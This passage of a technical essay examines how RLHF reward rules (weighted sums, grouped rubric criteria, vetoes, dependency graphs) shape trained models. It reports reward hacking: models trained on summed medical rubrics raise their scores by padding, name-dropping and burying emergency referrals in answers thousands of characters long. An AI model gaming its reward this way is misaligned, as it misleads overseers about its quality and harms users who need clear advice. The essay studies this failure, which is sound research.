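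Chen and colleagues also found that the weights depend on the prompt. Length counted for more after longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics. This finding doesn't show that the attributes of an answer interact with one another.

PRISM can't easily support a test of each person's composition rule. Participants held a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Participants also rated the seven perceived attributes only for the answer they had scored highest, so researchers can't compare its perceived accuracy or safety with that of the other answers.

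In the closest thing to a test of the rule, Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher. A weighted sum trained on pairs was right 66.2% of the time. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can represent curves and interactions, was right 66.9% of the time with the same inputs. The gain of 0.76 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.10) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about one more correct prediction in 130.

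The inputs were mostly crude text features, the ratings were noisy, and different rules often predict the same winner, so these results don't show that people nearly follow a weighted sum. The gain over a weighted sum could come entirely from nonlinear effects of individual features, for instance if extra length stops helping beyond some point. A comparison with an additive rule that allows such effects would show whether interactions between features added anything.

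*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) also used boosted decision trees, but with attributes closer to the ones people name. The trees predicted human choices between step-by-step answers to reasoning questions from marks for 12 attributes, such as correctness and conciseness. SHAP, a technique that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, most often gave the largest influence to correctness, plausibility and completeness. The paper did not compare the trees with an additive rule, so these rankings don't show whether the attributes interact. Some effects also changed direction depending on which judge supplied the marks. In one of the two datasets, conciseness counted in an answer's favour when Gemini 2.5 Flash marked it and against the answer when GPT-4o did.

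Of these two studies, only Chen and colleagues' compares a weighted sum with a more flexible rule. Both use existing answers, in which attributes tend to rise and fall together, rather than answers rewritten to change one attribute at a time. Neither compares additive and neural methods of combining several judges' scores. A single difference of 0.76 points is very little direct evidence about how people combine the attributes of AI answers. For AI judges, Pan and colleagues' experiment with conflicting rubric criteria provides more direct evidence, because the stable choices that models made without reasoning all matched a count of the criteria.

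### From ratings to choices

Reward models usually learn from choices, and the interaction found in the ratings in the ICLR reviews might not appear in choices. The imagined reviewer who adds the three marks but compresses the bottom of the rating scale would show a strong interaction in their ratings but none in their choices between papers.

Even the direction of an attribute's effect can differ. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to predict the rating of each answer and which answer in a conversation was rated highest. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was toxic, showed curiosity, told a personal story and so on. The table shows the effect of raising each probability by 10 percentage points, calculated from their coefficients.

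| Attribute | Odds of getting the highest rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 3.3% higher | 1.6% lower |
| Toxicity | 7.6% higher | 6.4% lower |

(The percentages in the paper are somewhat different because Kyrychenko and colleagues took a tenth of the effect of going from 0 to 1. The directions are the same.)

These results are compatible, even though both columns come from the same ratings. An average depends on how far apart the ratings are, while the winner depends only on their order. Suppose 60% of people give a blunt answer 90 points and the rest give it 5, while everyone gives a polite answer 60. The blunt answer has the lower average, 56, but it wins 60% of the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the ratings, which gives very low ratings even more influence. When they analysed each type of conversation separately, toxicity raised the odds of the highest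 rating only in conversations about controversial topics, where such divided reactions seem plausible.

The regressions add up the effects of the attributes, except that the researchers multiplied reasoning and nuance into one variable because the two tended to occur together. They imposed this multiplication rule too, for statistical convenience.

Ratings and choices can also agree. Participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey rated every proposal as well as choosing between them, and the main effects were similar. Safety proposals won more often and got higher ratings. The main difference was that Chinese participants rated all the proposals higher, which doesn't affect which one they choose.

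## What happens when a model is trained on the wrong composition rule?

A model trained on the wrong composition rule learns to write the answers that the rule overrates. This can happen even if the rule predicted evaluators' choices well, because training changes which answers the model writes. In the most direct experiment so far, training a model on the sum of a medical rubric's criteria raised its rubric score but more than halved its score on criteria that physicians had written. Requiring groups of the same rubric criteria to be met together reversed about a third of that loss.

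### Why good predictions are not enough

An equally weighted sum correctly predicts about 91% of the choices of the earlier evaluator, who judges each answer by the lower of its two marks. In every wrong prediction, the sum ranks a lopsided answer above a more balanced one. Suppose the best answers a model can give to some prompt have marks of (5,2), (3,3) and (2,5). The sum gives them scores of 7, 6 and 7, while the evaluator gives them 2, 3 and 2. Training on the sum therefore steers the model away from (3,3), the answer the evaluator likes best.

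Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a general condition for when more optimisation helps. Take a policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\eta\hat r}$ and rescales, where $\hat r$ is the learned score and $\eta$ is the strength of optimisation. (This is the solution of the standard RLHF objective, with $\eta=1/\beta$.) If $r$ is the true value, then

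$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r),$$

where both sides refer to the answers the policy currently writes. More optimisation helps only while the two scores are positively correlated among those answers. Across all 25 combinations of marks, the correlation between the sum and the minimum is 0.86. Across the three answers the model can manage, it is −1.

Bakshi and Bose tested this with simulated robots that searched for action sequences rated highly by a scorer trained on preferences. Harder search cut true performance by up to 76%, although the scorers still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. With a scorer trained on human labels, a robot that searched hard never opened a drawer in 20 runs, while the policy its search started from opened it in all 10 of its runs. The scorers were neural networks without named attributes, so the failures aren't specifically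 about composition rules, but they show that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to performance under optimisation.

More comparisons of the old model's answers may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that when a reward model can't represent the true reward, the best fit to the old model's answers is generally not the best fit to the new model's, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose the evaluator scores each answer by the lower of its accuracy and clarity, and the old model's answers are all more accurate than clear. A weighted sum with all its weight on clarity then fits the comparisons perfectly, but it gives the highest possible score to an answer with accuracy 1 and clarity 5, which the evaluator gives the lowest.

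Ackermann and colleagues propose retraining the reward model with more weight on old comparisons that the new policy would be likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But in the example, the old data contain no clear but inaccurate answers to give more weight to. If the reward must be a weighted sum, reweighting the comparisons can only find the weighted sum that best suits the new answers.

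### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a developer can choose between three policies, which score (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) on accuracy and clarity. If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1-w$, the weighted sums are

$$10w,\qquad 10(1-w),\qquad 4.$$

One of the first two policies always scores at least 5, so no non-negative weights select the balanced policy. The minimum rule does select it, because it scores 4 and the other two score 0.

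On a graph with one attribute on each axis, the line from (10,0) to (0,10) passes through (5,5), so (4,4) lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards until it last touches an available point, and that point is never (4,4). More generally, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that weighted sums can find only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary that a string pulled tight around the points would follow.

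Tuning the weights doesn't help the developer find a compromise. The model jumps from (10,0) with 51% of the weight on accuracy to (0,10) with 49%.

A method called Tchebycheff scalarisation can find the compromise. The developer picks an ideal point, here (10,10), and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it. The three policies' largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so with equal weights the balanced policy wins. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three decision policies, in which linear weights find only two and a version of Tchebycheff scalarisation finds all three.

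There is a good reply to this objection. The developer can use (10,0) half the time and (0,10) the other half, which gives (5,5) on average and beats the balanced policy on both attributes. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may randomise, weighted sums can find every policy whose averages no other policy improves on. (The weights may not settle how to mix, however. With equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of them tie at 5.)

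The reply works only if someone experiences the average. A delivery company does if it cares about total fuel and total time over thousands of trips. But a person who asks a chatbot one question gets only one of the two extremes. If they value answers by the minimum, either extreme is worth 0, while the balanced answer is worth 4.

Researchers who study reinforcement learning with several objectives distinguish between applying the composition rule to the average outcome and applying it to each outcome before averaging. For the even mixture, the minimum of the averages is 5 and the average of the minimums is 0. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends choosing between the two based on how people will use the policy. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives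 the example of a treatment that balances a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over patients.

Many reinforcement learning methods have trouble with the second approach because a nonlinear rule doesn't split into separate rewards for each step. This matters less when a judge scores a finished answer once, since the developer can apply any rule to that answer's scores before training averages the rewards.

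### The same medical criteria, added or grouped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests how aggregation affects a trained model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on the question-specific criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

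Training with the usual weighted sum as the reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

To change how the criteria were combined, a language model sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising emergencies or planning tests. A group earned its combined weight only if all its criteria were met. One version kept the wording of every criterion. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrote each group as a short paragraph and added a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. All the trained results below are averages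 over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Unchanged criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Unchanged criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

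In medicine, most of ProRubric's benefit came from grouping the criteria. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost when they were summed. Rewriting them and adding failure clauses recovered another 1.9 points, less than the variation between training runs. Without failure clauses, the rewritten groups did no better than groups with the original wording.

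Even ProRubric left the model far below its starting point on appropriateness. It still adds up scores across groups, so longer answers can still score higher, and the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers did better on appropriateness, reaching 66.3 with about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric, but it hurt performance more on medical and science exam questions.

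### How grouping changes the incentive

Let $p_i$ be the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$, $w_i$ the criterion's weight and $W$ the total weight, with all weights positive. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_ip_i/W$, ignoring clipping, so

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{W}.$$

A small improvement on any criterion pays the same however the answer does on the rest. If the criteria in a group $k$ with combined weight $W_k$ must hold jointly, and they hold independently of one another, the group contributes $W_k\prod_{j\in k}p_j/W$. The incentive becomes

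$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j.$$

Suppose ten criteria have equal weights and four of them form a group. The model meets three of the four 90% of the time, but it makes the right decision about urgency, the fourth, only 10% of the time. Under the sum, raising the probability of meeting any one criterion increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.1. Under the joint rule, the rate is 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 for urgency and 0.4 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.03 for each of the other three, so improving on urgency increases the reward nine times as fast.

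The researchers checked these incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Unchanged criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
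| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping. But it did not make the key advice more valuable, since deleting that advice lowered the score about as little as it did under the sum. Given the formula, this may be because an answer that already fails other criteria in the group has no credit to lose.

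The experiment is good evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores, but weak evidence for any particular replacement, because partial credit, a single group and one overall score all did about as well as strict groups. The judge also read each group as a whole and returned one verdict, so it may have judged the answers differently, in addition to the scores being combined differently. Multiplying the judge's original separate verdicts would isolate the effect of the rule.

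### Other explanations for the loss

Answer length seems to explain little of the low appropriateness under the weighted sum. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and cutting the weight of trivial ones didn't help either; appropriateness was 25.3.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored the weighted sum's appropriateness score to 49.3, but mostly by preventing learning, and coverage was only 28.4. The two rewards differed more clearly with a weaker penalty ($\beta=0.01$). The weighted sum then scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5.

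The choice of judge changed the size of the drop in score but not its direction. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had an agreement with physicians on such criteria close to that of physicians with one another (0.62 against 0.65). The second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave the untrained model 33.7, the model trained on the weighted sum 14.4, the one trained with plain grouping 22.4 and the one trained with ProRubric 20.3, so ProRubric lost the small lead over plain grouping that it had under the main judge. When shown no rubric, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

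*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* earlier reported a similar reversal and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. In its medical experiment, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without one preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and under 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. Training made answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

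*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to aggregation instead, but its results support both explanations. Adding a criterion to the weighted sum that asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria raised it to 34.9. The researchers reasonably don't count the extra criterion as part of their method, because it resembles the physicians' criteria, but adding it helped almost as much as grouping did. Combining the extra criterion with ProRubric gave 43.1.

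### Results by domain

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. For these comparisons, they measured appropriateness with four general criteria, including whether the answer avoids redundancy. The last two columns show how much the weighted sum rewards two kinds of padding, again on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance |
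|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Training on a weighted sum is therefore not always harmful. It improved the model for writing, though the researchers don't know why. In science, responses got no credit for just naming a topic because the criteria required specific derivations, but extra correct material still raised the score. Grouping the criteria without changing them helped in medicine and dialogue but hardly at all in science, where only the full method made a clear difference. Science questions had 7.5 criteria on average, while the others had 27 to 32, so we can't tell whether the subject or the structure of the rubric explains the different results.

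Judges also disagreed about whether the science answers had got worse. When they compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but also more redundant, and the two judges seem to weigh those qualities differently. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. Compensation is less of a problem when the goal is to include as much as possible.

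These experiments, like other comparisons of trained models, test a designer's rule against other criteria. They don't show how people combine attributes. The appropriateness score in the medical experiment is itself a weighted sum of the physicians' criteria.

### Credit when a precondition fails

A weighted sum pays for a clear explanation of a calculation even if the calculation is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, from June 2026, addresses this with a method called GEAR. A language model first draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. GEAR then replaces the judge's probability $p_i$ that criterion $i$ holds with

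$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where the product runs over the preconditions $j$ of criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if the precondition fails. The share is 0.6 for a weak precondition, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without it. GEAR then takes a weighted sum of the $q_i$.

Suppose the judge is 90% confident that the explanation is clear but only 10% confident that the calculation is right. If correctness is a strong precondition, the explanation counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25 instead of 0.9. The rule is no longer additive, because how much the explanation counts now depends on the judge's confidence in the calculation.

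Averaged over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, models trained with GEAR outscored models trained with a plain weighted sum by 72.6 to 66.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 73.9 to 66.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain depended on the particular dependencies in the graph. On the medical benchmark, the real graph scored 62.9, the plain sum 56.7, and a graph with randomly rewired connections 55.8. Writing the preconditions into the criteria and then adding them up as usual gave about half the benefit. Averaged over both models, this method scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the plain sum and 73.3 for GEAR. In blind comparisons, people preferred the answers from GEAR-trained models in 73% of the pairs that were not ties.

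The method reduced credit for criteria with failed preconditions by 96.5%, according to the training judge's scores. On 300 cases that people had labelled, it cut this undeserved credit by 88%, but it also removed 35% of the credit that answers deserved when the preconditions held.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

A developer may also train on a different rule from the one they wrote down. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, from November 2026, studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ is its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. If a judge's scores differ more between good and bad formatting than between accurate and inaccurate answers, formatting has a larger gain and therefore more influence, even when the two criteria have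 equal weights.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 6 and 6. Answer A meets only the first criterion, and answer B meets only the other two. If failed criteria score 0, A scores higher, 30 to 12, although it meets fewer criteria.

Ranking got worse when the researchers tried to fix this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

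To see why, let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be the number of the $K$ criteria it meets. The difference between two answers' rewards is exactly

$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk}),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain and $\varepsilon$ is the judge's error. Equalising the gains removes the middle term but also rescales the errors. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2 and typical errors of 3, dividing by the gains turns those errors into 0.15 and 1.5. The error on the second criterion is now larger than the reward for meeting it.

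Unequal gains can also help when the better answer happens to meet the criteria with large gains. The original scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the middle term favoured the better answer and 86% when it favoured the worse one. The researchers' method, which clips extreme scores, raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.2% and 16.1%. A model scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training with raw scores and 52.2 after training with clipped scores.

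This study ranks answers by how many criteria each one meets and treats that ranking as correct. It therefore tests how closely a judge's scores match an equally weighted count, not whether counting is the right rule. The researchers also report that using one dataset's official importance weights often failed to improve accuracy, which is unsurprising because the correct ranking ignores importance.

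### The costs of joint criteria and vetoes

Rules that limit how much a strength can make up for a weakness give the model less to learn from. Suppose an answer must meet five criteria and has an independent 30% chance of meeting each one. Only 0.24% of answers will meet all five. If training compares eight answers per prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 2%. If all eight fail, they receive the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. When ProRubric used a single group of criteria, all the answers in a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time.

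Requiring every criterion to be met also makes the reward more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria an answer meets, a perfect answer to a ten-criterion rubric averages 95% of the reward under an equally weighted sum, but gets the reward only about 60% of the time if all ten must be met. Real judges can do much worse on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%.

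Judges can also be too lenient on criteria with several parts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. The most common error, in 33% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of such a criterion. A designer who tells the judge that "all of these must hold" may therefore get a more compensatory rule than intended.

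A veto extends the joint requirement to the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) uses vetoes to stop models from exploiting a rubric, with the formula

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_{k}s_k,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary rubric reward and $s_k$ is 0 if the answer violates constraint $k$ and 1 otherwise. One violation cancels everything, so a model can't buy its way out with extra material. But with three constraints and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a blameless answer loses its whole reward 14% of the time. The reward also doesn't distinguish an answer with one violation from an answer that is wrong throughout, so it gives a model that violates a constraint in every answer no reason to improve.

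Softer rules can avoid some of these problems. GEAR tested a version that used the same graph but removed all credit whenever a precondition failed. Its average scores were 64.0 for Qwen and 64.1 for Llama, below those of the plain weighted sum. Discounting the credit instead raised scores well above the plain sum's. In the ProRubric experiment, giving groups partial credit on a four-level scale lowered appropriateness by only half a point, well within the variation between runs.
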